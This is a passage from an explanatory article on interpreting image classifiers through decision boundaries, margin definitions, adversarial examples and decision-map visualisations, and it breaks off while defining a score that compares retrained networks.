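# Interpreting classifiers through decision boundaries, confidence margins and latent-space geometry

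## Decision boundaries, margins and latent spaces

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match those of a set of examples. The trained classifier labels every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set, so it divides the space of inputs into decision regions, one for each label. The borders between these regions make up the decision boundary. Researchers study where the borders run, how far ordinary inputs lie from them and how the classes are arranged inside the network. They use the results to support two different claims, that people can understand a model and that small disturbances to an input will not change the model's answer.

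### From scores to a boundary

Most modern classifiers do not produce a label directly. For K classes the network computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, which researchers call logits. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between the two logits. If a model is calibrated, the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Calibration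 depends on the model and the data, not on the softmax formula.

The boundary between two classes consists of the inputs at which their logits tie for the highest. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j more broadly, as every point where their two scores are equal, including points where a third class beats both and the label does not change. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) places a point on the boundary between i and j if an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one to the other. For continuous scores, this agrees with a tie for the highest score, apart from odd cases such as two scores that touch without crossing.

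### Distance to a linear boundary

The simplest classifier has two classes and a single score, s = w·x + b, where x holds the input features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. A positive score gives one class and a negative score the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general.

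To find the distance from x to that boundary, consider a displacement δ. It changes the score by w·δ. Among displacements of a given length, the one parallel to w changes the score most, by ‖w‖ times the length of δ, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a displacement of length at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and a step of exactly that length along the line of w is enough. So

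distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the point x = (2, 1) has a score of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1. Since w has length 1, the distance from x to the boundary is also 1, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2). The probability of the positive class is σ(1), or about 0.73.

Multiplying w and b by 5 multiplies every score by 5. No score changes sign, so every input keeps its label and the boundary stays where it was. The score at x and the length of w both become 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is still 1, but the probability rises to σ(5), or 0.993. Someone who saw only the two probabilities would wrongly conclude that x is farther from the second classifier's boundary.

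The distance also depends on the norm used to measure it, so a reported distance is incomplete unless the norm is stated. Work on robustness often uses the max norm, which measures a change by the largest amount that any single feature moves. The divisor is then the sum of the absolute weights, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the distance in the example falls to about 0.71. Moving both features by that amount at once reaches the boundary.

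### Four margins

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that the literature uses "margin" interchangeably for differences between outputs and for distances in the input or in hidden layers. The input margin is the distance in input space from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. The probabilistic margin is the predicted probability of one class minus the highest probability among the others. The latent margin is the distance to the boundary from the network's internal representation of the input. The worked example has no hidden layer, so its latent margin is the same as its input margin.

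| Margin at x = (2, 1) | w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 | Both multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input margin | 1 | 1 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 5 |
| Probabilistic margin | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Latent margin | 1 | 1 |

Definitions of the logit margin also differ in whether they subtract from the logit of the predicted class or that of the true class. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the predicted class, so its margin is never negative. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the true class, so its margin is negative whenever the classifier is wrong. The same choice arises for the probabilistic margin. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs but can give different averages over a whole test set.

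### Why a deep network has no formula for the input margin

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear step, the layers would combine into one linear function, and the formula above would be enough.

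A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU is either on or off at a given input, and for a fixed pattern of on and off, the difference between two logits is a linear function with its own w and b. For the pattern at x, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ is the distance from x to the nearest point where the two logits would be equal if that pattern held everywhere. But some ReLU may flip before that point is reached, which changes w and b. The real boundary may then be closer in another direction, or there may be no boundary in the direction the formula assumes. An exact method has to take other patterns into account, and n ReLUs allow up to 2^n of them.

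*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The paper adds that approximation can be hard too. When changes are measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the features, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance to the decision boundary, where n is the number of neurons, again unless P = NP.

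*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network's output ever reaches zero is NP-complete, even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the corresponding question for networks without nonlinear functions to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. All of these are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to handle.

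In practice researchers bracket the distance. A search that finds some nearby input with a different label gives an upper limit, since an even closer one may exist. For a lower limit they need the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs, so that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the winning class leads every other class by at least m, and each lead, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L. No lead can then vanish within a distance of m/L. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the bound with a separate constant for each rival class. In the worked example the constant is ‖w‖, and the bound gives 1/1 before the rescaling and 5/5 after it, which is the exact distance both times. In a deep network, a constant valid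 for all inputs may be far larger than the slope near any particular one. The bound still holds then, but it can be too small to be of much use.

Ngnawé and colleagues also point out that a Lipschitz constant does not make the logit margin a measure of distance. Suppose L is 5, and one input lies at distance 1 from the boundary with a logit margin of 4, while another lies at distance 3 with a logit margin of 2. Both margins are below the limit of L times the distance (5 and 15), but the second input is safer despite its smaller margin. Lee and colleagues nonetheless use small logit margins to identify inputs near the boundary, because the distance itself is "not directly computable". This substitution is common, but whether it works needs to be tested on each model.

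### Distance in the latent space

Inside the network the geometry becomes simple again at the last step. The hidden layers turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), and the space of such lists is a latent space. In most classifiers the final layer is linear, so each class k has its own weights and constant, and z_k = w_k·h(x) + b_k. The boundary between the predicted class y and a rival k is therefore a hyperplane in this space, with w_y − w_k in the place of w. Putting that into the distance formula gives

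latent distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

and the latent margin is the smallest of these values over all the rivals.

The class with the second-highest logit may not be the one with the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the logits are 5 for the winning class, 3 for class A and 2 for class B, and the weight vectors of A and B are at distances of 1 and 6 from the winning class's. The boundary with A is 2/1 = 2 away, and the boundary with B is 3/6 = 0.5 away. Ngnawé and colleagues state that if the weight vectors of all classes are the same distance apart, the logit margin is the latent margin times a constant, so the class with the second-highest logit also has the nearest boundary.

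Latent distances have no natural unit, though. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by a positive constant c multiplies its outputs by c. If the next layer's weights are then divided by c, the network computes the same function as before, but distances at the first layer are c times as large. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes the same effect of scaling on distances measured at a layer. Two networks can therefore have different raw latent margins just because their layers are scaled differently.

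Converting a latent distance into an input distance requires knowing how much the hidden layers stretch the space. A change too small to notice in a photograph can move its latent representation h(x) a long way. The nearest boundary point in latent space also may not represent any input. For instance, ReLU outputs are never negative, but the nearest point on the hyperplane may have negative coordinates.

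### How distance became a goal of training

Classifiers have used linear boundaries since the field began. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) starts the field's history with R. A. Fisher, who in 1936 studied how to separate two normally distributed populations. The best rule is generally quadratic, but it is linear when both populations have the same covariance. Fisher recommended a linear rule even when the covariances differ, because a small dataset is not enough to estimate all the parameters of a quadratic one. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that Cortes and Vapnik date to 1962, also separates classes with a hyperplane, in the space of its last layer of units.

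If one hyperplane can separate the training examples, usually many can, and some will do badly on new data. In 1965, Vladimir Vapnik proposed choosing the one with the largest margin between the two classes. As in the worked example, w and b can be multiplied by any positive factor without moving the boundary, so the method fixes their scale by requiring y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training example x_i, where the label y_i is +1 or −1. The closest examples then have a score of exactly 1 or −1 and lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the largest margin. Minimising w·w under these constraints is a quadratic programming problem with a single solution.

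Only the closest examples, the support vectors, determine that solution. Cortes and Vapnik cite a bound that explains the method's appeal. The expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, a ratio that does not include the number of dimensions.

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, extended the method to curved boundaries, such as polynomial ones. Their algorithm in effect draws a hyperplane in a much larger space of derived features, without computing those features explicitly. Cortes and Vapnik then added the soft margin, which lets some training examples violate the constraints with a penalty, so that the method also works on overlapping classes. The result is the support vector machine (SVM). When its boundary is curved, the margin it maximises is a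 distance in the feature space, so this margin is closer to a latent margin than to an input margin. Vapnik and his colleagues wanted to reduce errors on new examples from the same source, not on deliberately altered ones, which distinguishes their work from most later work on margins.

Training could not maximise the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary, so Elsayed and colleagues maximised a linear approximation of it, at the input and at hidden layers. With 80% of the training labels on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) replaced at random, their best network reached 96.4% accuracy, against 93.9% for ordinary training. Their method took 20% to 60% more computing time. They also report accuracy gains under particular attacks that deliberately disturb the input, of up to 21% on MNIST and up to 11% on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), but the true input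 margins remain unknown.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter its predicted label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They looked for the smallest change r that gives x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value valid. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest such r over all the wrong labels is as long as the input margin. They could only approximate it, but for every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

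Their MNIST experiments show that a classifier's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to how close its decision boundary is. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations designed for that classifier, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The boundary was close in a few directions, but random noise almost never moves an image in those directions.

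*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that these failures, which Szegedy's group had called blind spots of deep networks, come mainly from linear behavior. Many people had suspected extreme nonlinearity. For a linear score, shifting each of n features by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if the average absolute weight is m. The effect therefore grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.1, the score moves by 7.84, which is enough to take a probability from 0.98 to 0.02.

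Their demonstration used logistic regression, the linear classifier from the worked example, to tell 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, they used the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the training error, then moved every pixel by ε in that direction. This "fast gradient sign method" is exact for logistic regression and approximate for deeper networks.

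Adversarial training includes such inputs in training, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight to ordinary examples and half to perturbed ones, which they regenerated as the network changed. Error on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%. The 17.9% figure is for a one-step attack, and a multi-step search might well have found more errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also report a version of the unit problem described earlier. When they perturbed hidden layers instead of the input, networks with unbounded activations increased those activations until the perturbation was small by comparison.

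Ten years later the gap had narrowed, but Ngnawé and colleagues write that adversarially trained models are still far less accurate under attack than on ordinary inputs.

### Understanding a model and being unable to disturb it

A classifier is robust if its label stays the same under specified changes to the input. Claiming robustness requires specifying the permitted changes, their size and the set of inputs. The claim is then either true or false, even if it is hard to check. A classifier is interpretable if a person can tell why it decides as it does. Evidence of interpretability therefore has to involve a person at some point, for example someone who uses an explanation to predict what the model will do with an input they have not seen.

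Interpretability and robustness do not imply each other. The logistic regression that told 3s from 7s has a flat boundary, so anyone can read its weights and calculate by hand an image's exact distance from the boundary and the most damaging perturbation. Yet it misclassified 99% of the perturbed digits. Even its interpretability is open to doubt, since Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the pattern of its weights' signs has no recognisable connection to 3s and 7s. A Lipschitz bound, meanwhile, can prove that a label holds within some radius without revealing the reasons for the label. Robustness does not guarantee accuracy either, since no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that labels every image a 7.

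Szegedy and colleagues already separated the study of what individual units in a network respond to from the study of adversarial examples, giving half of their paper to each. They found that random combinations of units look just as meaningful as single ones. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) lists adversarial examples among interpretation methods, but adds that they interpret the network's vulnerability.

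There is some evidence of a connection. Goodfellow and colleagues found the weights of their adversarially trained network "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of the ordinary one. They judged this from pictures of the weights and did not test whether the pictures would help anyone predict the network's decisions.

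## Two-dimensional decision maps of a classifier

When a classifier has only two input features, its decision regions are easy to draw by colouring each point of the plane according to the label the classifier gives it. An MNIST digit has 784 values, one per pixel, so its data space cannot be drawn this way. A decision map attempts a similar picture for such data, with one colour per class. Because the map covers only a thin part of the data space, readers cannot safely treat its coloured areas as the decision regions themselves, or the distance to the nearest border on the map as the input margin.

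### How to make a decision map

The procedure has five steps.

1. Apply a projection, a function P that gives each high-dimensional data point x a position P(x) in the plane. Common choices are t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that try to keep neighbouring data points together.
2. Fit an inverse projection, a function P⁻¹ that assigns a high-dimensional data point to each position in the plane. The fitting makes P⁻¹(P(x)) as close as possible to x for the points in the dataset.
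3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and compute P⁻¹(p) for every pixel p. For MNIST, each result is a complete synthetic image with 784 values of its own.
4. Run the classifier f on that synthetic input.
5. Colour the pixel according to the label, f(P⁻¹(p)). Many maps also use brightness to show the classifier's confidence.

The map therefore shows the real classifier's labels for synthetic inputs. P⁻¹ is not an inverse in the mathematical sense. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, give the example of a sphere flattened onto a plane. Two points, one from each side of the sphere, land on the same position, and no function can return both. There is also no correct answer to compare P⁻¹ with in the gaps between projected data points, which is where a map would add most to an ordinary scatter plot.

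### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

The best-known methods differ in the first two steps. DBM (decision boundary map) typically uses UMAP as its projection and trains a neural network, NNinv, to map points in the plane back to the data space. NNinv works with any projection, so the user can replace UMAP. SDBM (supervised decision boundary map) trains a single system to do both mappings. Its maps are smoother, but the user can no longer choose the projection. In both methods, the classifier determines the colours of the map but not the positions of the points.

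Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, let the classifier influence the layout too. They measure the distance between two images along the straight line from one to the other, divided into short steps:

d(x, y) ≈ sum over the steps of [(1 − λ) × change in predicted probabilities + λ × length of the step]

DeepView sets λ to 0.65. The distance between two points increases if the line connecting them leaves a decision region and comes back, so two ships with a strip of "car" between them are further apart. UMAP then lays out the points according to these distances. To map a pixel back to the input space, DeepView computes a weighted average of learned reference points, with the most weight on those near the pixel.

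Schulz and colleagues compared two layouts of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested how often a point's five nearest neighbours in the plane predicted the label that the network gave it. The neighbours were right for 18.3% of points with ordinary UMAP, which used ordinary distances between images, and for 96.3% with DeepView's distances. The network had a test accuracy of 91.7%, so the poor grouping in the UMAP layout came from the projection. DeepView's layout used the network's predictions, so tidy groups in it partly repeat those predictions and are not independent evidence of a wide margin.

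They also found that the map's colour at an image's position matched the network's prediction for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse projection and 83.3% of other images.

### The surface behind the picture

Wang and Telea wanted to know which part of the data space a map covers. They used the Iris dataset of flower measurements, keeping its last three features and two of its three species, which left 100 flowers. The two species overlap slightly, so no flat boundary separates them perfectly. With only three features, the whole data space can be drawn in three dimensions.

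They trained six classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 units, a decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. To find the true decision regions, they ran each classifier at every point of a 150 × 150 × 150 grid (3,375,000 points). They then made maps with DBM, SDBM and DeepView, and drew each map pixel p at its position P⁻¹(p) in the same space.

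In every case the pixels formed a curved surface through the flower data and left out the rest of the space. A border on a decision map is therefore the line where this surface crosses the true decision boundary, which it met roughly at right angles. The DBM and SDBM surfaces were smooth and missed many of the flowers, so these maps show more of how the classifier extrapolates. DeepView's surface was rougher and ran from flower to flower, so its map stays closer to the data.

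The decision tree assigned one of its two classes to two separate blocks of the space, one above the other. DBM's map showed two separate areas for that class, but the SDBM and DeepView maps did not. Someone who had only the SDBM or DeepView map would have miscounted the regions, with no sign of the error.

DBM failed too when Wang and Telea (2025) repeated the test in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, using six inverse projections and replacing DBM's UMAP projection with MDS. None of the six maps showed the two blocks as separate, so DBM's earlier success seems to have depended on where its surface happened to lie. DeepView made the opposite error. It drew disconnected areas for logistic regression, whose true boundary is a flat plane with one region on each side.

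### Measuring the surface in higher dimensions

Nobody can draw the surface for data with hundreds of features, so Wang and Telea estimated its local dimension. For each point, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the 120 nearest neighbours. The local dimension is the smallest number of these directions that account for more than 95% of the variance. A flat sheet of paper has a local dimension of 2, even in a space of 784 dimensions.

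They applied this to five datasets of 5,000 points each. Three contained synthetic round clusters in 10, 30 and 100 dimensions. The others were MNIST and HAR, a set of smartphone motion recordings with 561 features. The table gives the average local dimension of the original data and of the same points after they were mapped to the plane and back.

| | 10-D clusters | 30-D clusters | 100-D clusters | HAR | MNIST |
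|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.67 | 26.05 | 66.13 | 54.01 | 53.33 |
| After DBM | 2.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| After SDBM | 2.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| After DeepView | 3.74 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 6.85 | 6.02 |

Wang and Telea then measured the local dimension of the maps themselves, at 500 × 500 pixels. For DBM and SDBM it was exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.20, with a peak of 9 near some of the HAR data. When they enlarged the areas of high dimension and sampled them more finely, the dimension there fell to nearly 2. Similarly, a large patch of crumpled paper extends in several directions, but a small enough patch is nearly flat.

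The estimates for the original data are less certain. Other researchers have put the local dimension of MNIST at 13 to 33, well below 53. In the 2025 study, Wang and Telea counted only directions with at least 1% of the variance and got 20.04 for MNIST and 39.63 for the 100-dimensional clusters, the latter far too low. But whichever figure is right for the data, the dimension of the maps stays close to 2.

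A smooth function of two coordinates, like those in DBM, can produce only a surface, as Wang and Telea more or less concede. They point out that the number of coordinates alone does not guarantee this, because space-filling curves, known since 1890, can cover a whole square with a single line. The experiment adds a measurement of how crumpled the surface is at the scale of an actual picture, and for two of the three methods it is hardly crumpled at all.

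### Distance on the map and distance to the boundary

Since the drawn borders are real points of the decision boundary, one might hope to read the input margin from the map. Suppose that the boundary is flat near an input x, at distance d, and that the map's surface is flat too and meets the boundary at an angle θ. Walking along the surface from x, the shortest way to the border is

d / sin θ

Where the map's surface meets the decision boundary at 90 degrees, the distance to the boundary along the map equals the input margin. At 30 degrees it is twice the margin, and at 3 degrees about 19 times. So even a map drawn perfectly to scale would give only an upper limit on the margin.

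High dimensions make small angles more likely. For a flat surface with a random orientation in n dimensions, the typical factor is about √(n/2), or 20 for the 784 dimensions of MNIST. This is only an illustration, because decision maps follow the data and are not random. Still, the estimate fits the random-noise results of Szegedy's group. A surface has only two directions at each point, so, like random noise, it can easily miss the few directions in which a small change alters the classification.

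Distances on real decision maps do not match distances in the data space. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) compared the two for a neural network trained on MNIST in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*. For every pixel of a map, they took the synthetic image that the pixel represents and ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that alters the image's label. The distance from a pixel to the nearest border on the map did not reflect the distance that DeepFool found. Within a single coloured area, the DeepFool distance varied in complex ways, and some entire areas lay close to the boundary. The confidence display did not show this, because confidence was near its maximum almost everywhere except along the borders.

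To test whether the hidden closeness mattered, Machado and colleagues took ten synthetic images from one of these fragile areas, gave them wrong labels and added them to the 5,000 training images. On the retrained network's map, one region had grown until it cut through its neighbours. In a second trial, in another area, two parts of a region joined up. The experiment tested the effect of retraining rather than of disturbing a single input, but it shows that areas that look alike on a map can differ greatly.

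They also calculated how much the synthetic input changes when the position on the map shifts slightly. Where this rate is high, neighbouring pixels represent very different inputs. Two such places were next to borders, so the exact positions of those borders could be misleading.

### What the maps still show

Wang and Telea do not dismiss decision maps. In the 2024 test, the maps correctly showed smooth boundaries for the support vector machine, logistic regression and the neural network, and more jagged ones for the other three classifiers. The surface can give this kind of general impression without covering the whole space, as long as the part it covers is typical.

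The 2025 results limit this defence. The border on a map can be jagged because the boundary is jagged or because the surface is. DeepView and iLAMP, whose surface broke into disconnected triangles, drew complicated borders even for the three smooth classifiers. With a crumpled surface, a slight change in the classifier can also change the map a lot. Wang and Telea therefore recommend methods with smooth surfaces, such as DBM and SDBM, over DeepView and iLAMP, which they advise against, although smooth surfaces lie further from the data points. A jagged border is some evidence of a jagged boundary on a DBM map, but very little on a DeepView map.

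Maps can also reveal individual oddities. Schulz and colleagues found a pocket labelled "car" inside the ship area of their CIFAR-10 map, though the synthetic images in it still looked like ships. They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after planting a backdoor, which is a small added pattern that makes the network give a wrong label. They then mapped 600 test images, including 20 with the pattern. In a suspicious area of the map, they found synthetic images of bags with a pattern in one corner, which the network labelled as trousers.

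These findings hold despite the surface problem, because anyone can run the classifier on the image and confirm the label. But a map without pockets shows only that the surface did not pass through any, so the classifier may still have some. The backdoor was visible in a map made from data that already contained backdoored images, so a map made from clean data might not reveal it.

*Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) reports a case study in which decision maps gave geologists extra insight into a model that classifies mineral deposits by how they formed. The study also exposed gaps in the technique.

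### Moving the surface, or choosing a different one

*LCIP* (loss-controlled inverse projection; Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. One network compresses the information that the projection discards into 16 numbers, z, for each data point. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the data point from z and the point's position in the plane. A third network predicts the position from z, and training penalises the first network when this prediction is accurate, so that z holds mostly what the position leaves out. On MNIST with t-SNE, the position determined which digit appeared, and z determined its style, such as its slant.

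For a pixel p with no data point, LCIP estimates z_p from the data points around it. The user then picks a position p_s on the map, a target data point and a strength α. If Δz is the difference between the target's z and the z at p_s, the new inverse projection is

P⁻¹(p) = decoder(p, z_p + α K(p, p_s) Δz)

where K is 1 at p_s and falls towards 0 further away. The surface bulges towards the target when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. In an example with three features and six classes, changing α revealed parts of the classifier's behaviour that the original map had missed.

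Without user control, LCIP's surface had a local dimension of about 2, like the others. When Wang and colleagues pooled the surfaces for 50 values of α, the dimension rose to about 3, because each value gives a surface and together the surfaces fill a volume. This is an improvement, but three dimensions are still few compared with the estimates for MNIST. The user also has to choose where to look, because LCIP cannot steer the surface towards the nearest part of the boundary.

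Wang and colleagues tested LCIP with 15 people, who judged, ordered and edited pictures of animals. All 15 transferred a dog's smile to other dogs, though generally not to cats. None of the tasks involved predicting a classifier's decisions, so the study does not show whether a movable map makes a classifier easier to understand. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that users cannot easily tell what z will control in a new dataset.

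*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) changes the projection instead. It projects Shapley values to the plane in place of the data. A feature's Shapley value estimates how much the feature contributes to the classifier's output by comparing the output with and without it, averaged over combinations of the other features. Inputs that the classifier treats alike therefore end up close together. The inverse projection still maps points in the plane to ordinary inputs, because the classifier needs those.

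Watkin and colleagues measured map accuracy, the share of data points that lie on a pixel whose colour matches the classifier's prediction for that point.

| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary data | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 (four classes of CIFAR-10) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

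On the ordinary map of SVHN, about three quarters of the images had a colour that contradicted the classifier's label. The map's many small islands were not reliable evidence about the classifier, and ShapDBM removed most of them. On the other two datasets, ShapDBM did worse by this measure. The text of the paper gives 95.8% for the ordinary MNIST map, which does not change the comparison. The computation is also slow, taking about 21 hours for SVHN, although a subset of 10,000 images took about three hours and reached 86.2%.

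In the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate areas, which contained bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones. Watkin and colleagues therefore filtered the images in these two classes to keep only their edges. Accuracy rose by 1.3%, compared with 0.65% in earlier work that had filtered every class. The gain may not carry over to ordinary use, because selecting images by class requires their labels, which a classifier does not have for new images.

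ShapDBM still shows a fixed surface. Its synthetic inputs also resemble the data less. On CIFAR-4, the round trip produced images that did not look like the originals, both with ShapDBM and with the ordinary map. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable or even useful, because the map shows the classifier's behaviour further from the data. That is reasonable if the aim is to see how the classifier extrapolates, but the map colour for an unrecognisable image is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real photographs.

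### t-SNE and UMAP plots of latent representations

Papers on classifiers often include a t-SNE or UMAP scatter plot of the latent representations of test inputs, coloured by class. This plot is simpler than a decision map because it involves no inverse projection and shows no decision boundary. Readers still tend to take compact, well-separated groups as a sign that the network keeps its classes far apart.

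The way t-SNE works shows why the gaps cannot carry that meaning. For each pair of points at distance d_ij, it computes the similarity

p_(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. It then looks for positions in the plane that reproduce these similarities as well as possible. The scale σ_i differs from point to point, because t-SNE adjusts it until every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A group that is ten times as spread out gets scales ten times as large, so it can occupy the same area in the plot as a compact group. The size of a group is therefore no guide to its spread.

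Adding a constant c to every squared distance leaves the similarities unchanged, and therefore the best layouts too. The numerator and every term of the sum shrink by the same factor, which cancels, just as softmax is unchanged when a constant is added to all logits. Real data can have distances shifted in this way. If each point has its own extra dimension, in which its value is √(c/2) and every other point's value is 0, the squared distance between any two points increases by exactly c.

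Suppose the squared distances are 1 within a class and 9 between two classes, so points of different classes are three times as far apart as points of the same class. Adding c = 99 to each squared distance gives 100 and 108, and points of different classes are then only 4% further apart. Yet t-SNE has the same best layouts for both datasets, so it can show almost imperceptible clusters as clearly as strong ones. The version of UMAP that Schulz and colleagues describe subtracts each point's squared distance to its nearest neighbour before computing the similarities, so the constant disappears there too.

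This proves that exaggeration can be extreme, but not that it is in any given plot. The CIFAR-4 results include a recent example of a misleadingly clear plot. The t-SNE plot of Shapley values separated the classes more clearly than the plot of the ordinary data, especially deer from cats, but map accuracy was lower. The plot contained a large cluster of aeroplanes, yet only about 16% of the images that the classifier called aeroplanes lay on pixels coloured as aeroplane. The inverse projection may be partly responsible, so these results do not test t-SNE alone.

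Overlap can also mislead. In a projection of animal faces, Wang and colleagues found that cats and wild animals overlapped, although the two groups were separable in the data. In a crowded plot, the visible colour also depends on the order in which the software draws the dots. Testing whether a network confuses two classes, or whether a large latent margin separates them, therefore requires distances computed in the latent space before projection, because overlaps and gaps in the plot do not prove either.

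## Slices through three images: comparing the boundaries of retrained networks

The surface behind a decision map is curved, and its position depends on a fitted inverse projection. Three images determine a flat plane through the input space without any fitting. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) used such planes to compare networks trained separately on the same data. Every network receives the same inputs, so any difference between two slices comes from the networks.

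### The three-image plane

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be three images, each a list of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Every point of the plane through them has the form

x = (1 − a − b) x₁ + a x₂ + b x₃

With a = b = 0, this is the first image. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, it is an even blend of the first two, like a double exposure. No weight is negative inside the triangle formed by the three images, but at least one is negative outside it, which amounts to subtracting at least one of the images.

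Somepalli and colleagues lay a rectangular grid over the triangle and a little beyond it, run the network at every grid point, and colour each point by the label the network predicts.

### Why the planes pass through real images

Slices through three images of random pixels contain almost no class boundaries. In those plotted by Somepalli and colleagues, a DenseNet labelled every point a bird, and a vision transformer labelled every point a frog or an automobile.

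They also proved a lemma that explains such blankness for smooth networks. Let f be one output of the network, between 0 and 1, for images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖

The longest distance between two images is √n, so L limits how much the output can change over that distance. Let m be the median output over all possible images. Then an image of uniformly random pixels has an output within t of m with probability at least

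1 − L exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The proof starts from the set of images with outputs of m or less, which fills at least half of the space. For any set that large, a known geometric result limits the share of the space that lies further than ε away to exp(−2πε²) / (2πε). At ε = 1 this limit is 0.03%, whatever the number of dimensions, although the longest distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55. So almost every image is close to one with an output of m or less, and over such a short distance the output cannot rise far above m. Setting ε = t√n/L limits the rise to t. The same argument, starting from the images with outputs of m or more, limits the fall.

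For CIFAR-10 and t = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 99.99% if L is 5 and about 92% if L is 10. If L is 28, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. L is at least about that large if a perturbation of length 1 can lower one of the network's probabilities by 0.5, because the slope is then at least 0.5 and L is at least 0.5 × 55. The lemma may therefore not be useful for networks that are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. For these networks, the blank slices are better evidence than the proof.

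Training shapes the boundary mostly around the data, so Somepalli and colleagues drew their planes through training images.

### The reproducibility score

To compare two networks, they count the grid points to which both give the same label:

R = average over planes of (points with the same label / all points in the grid)

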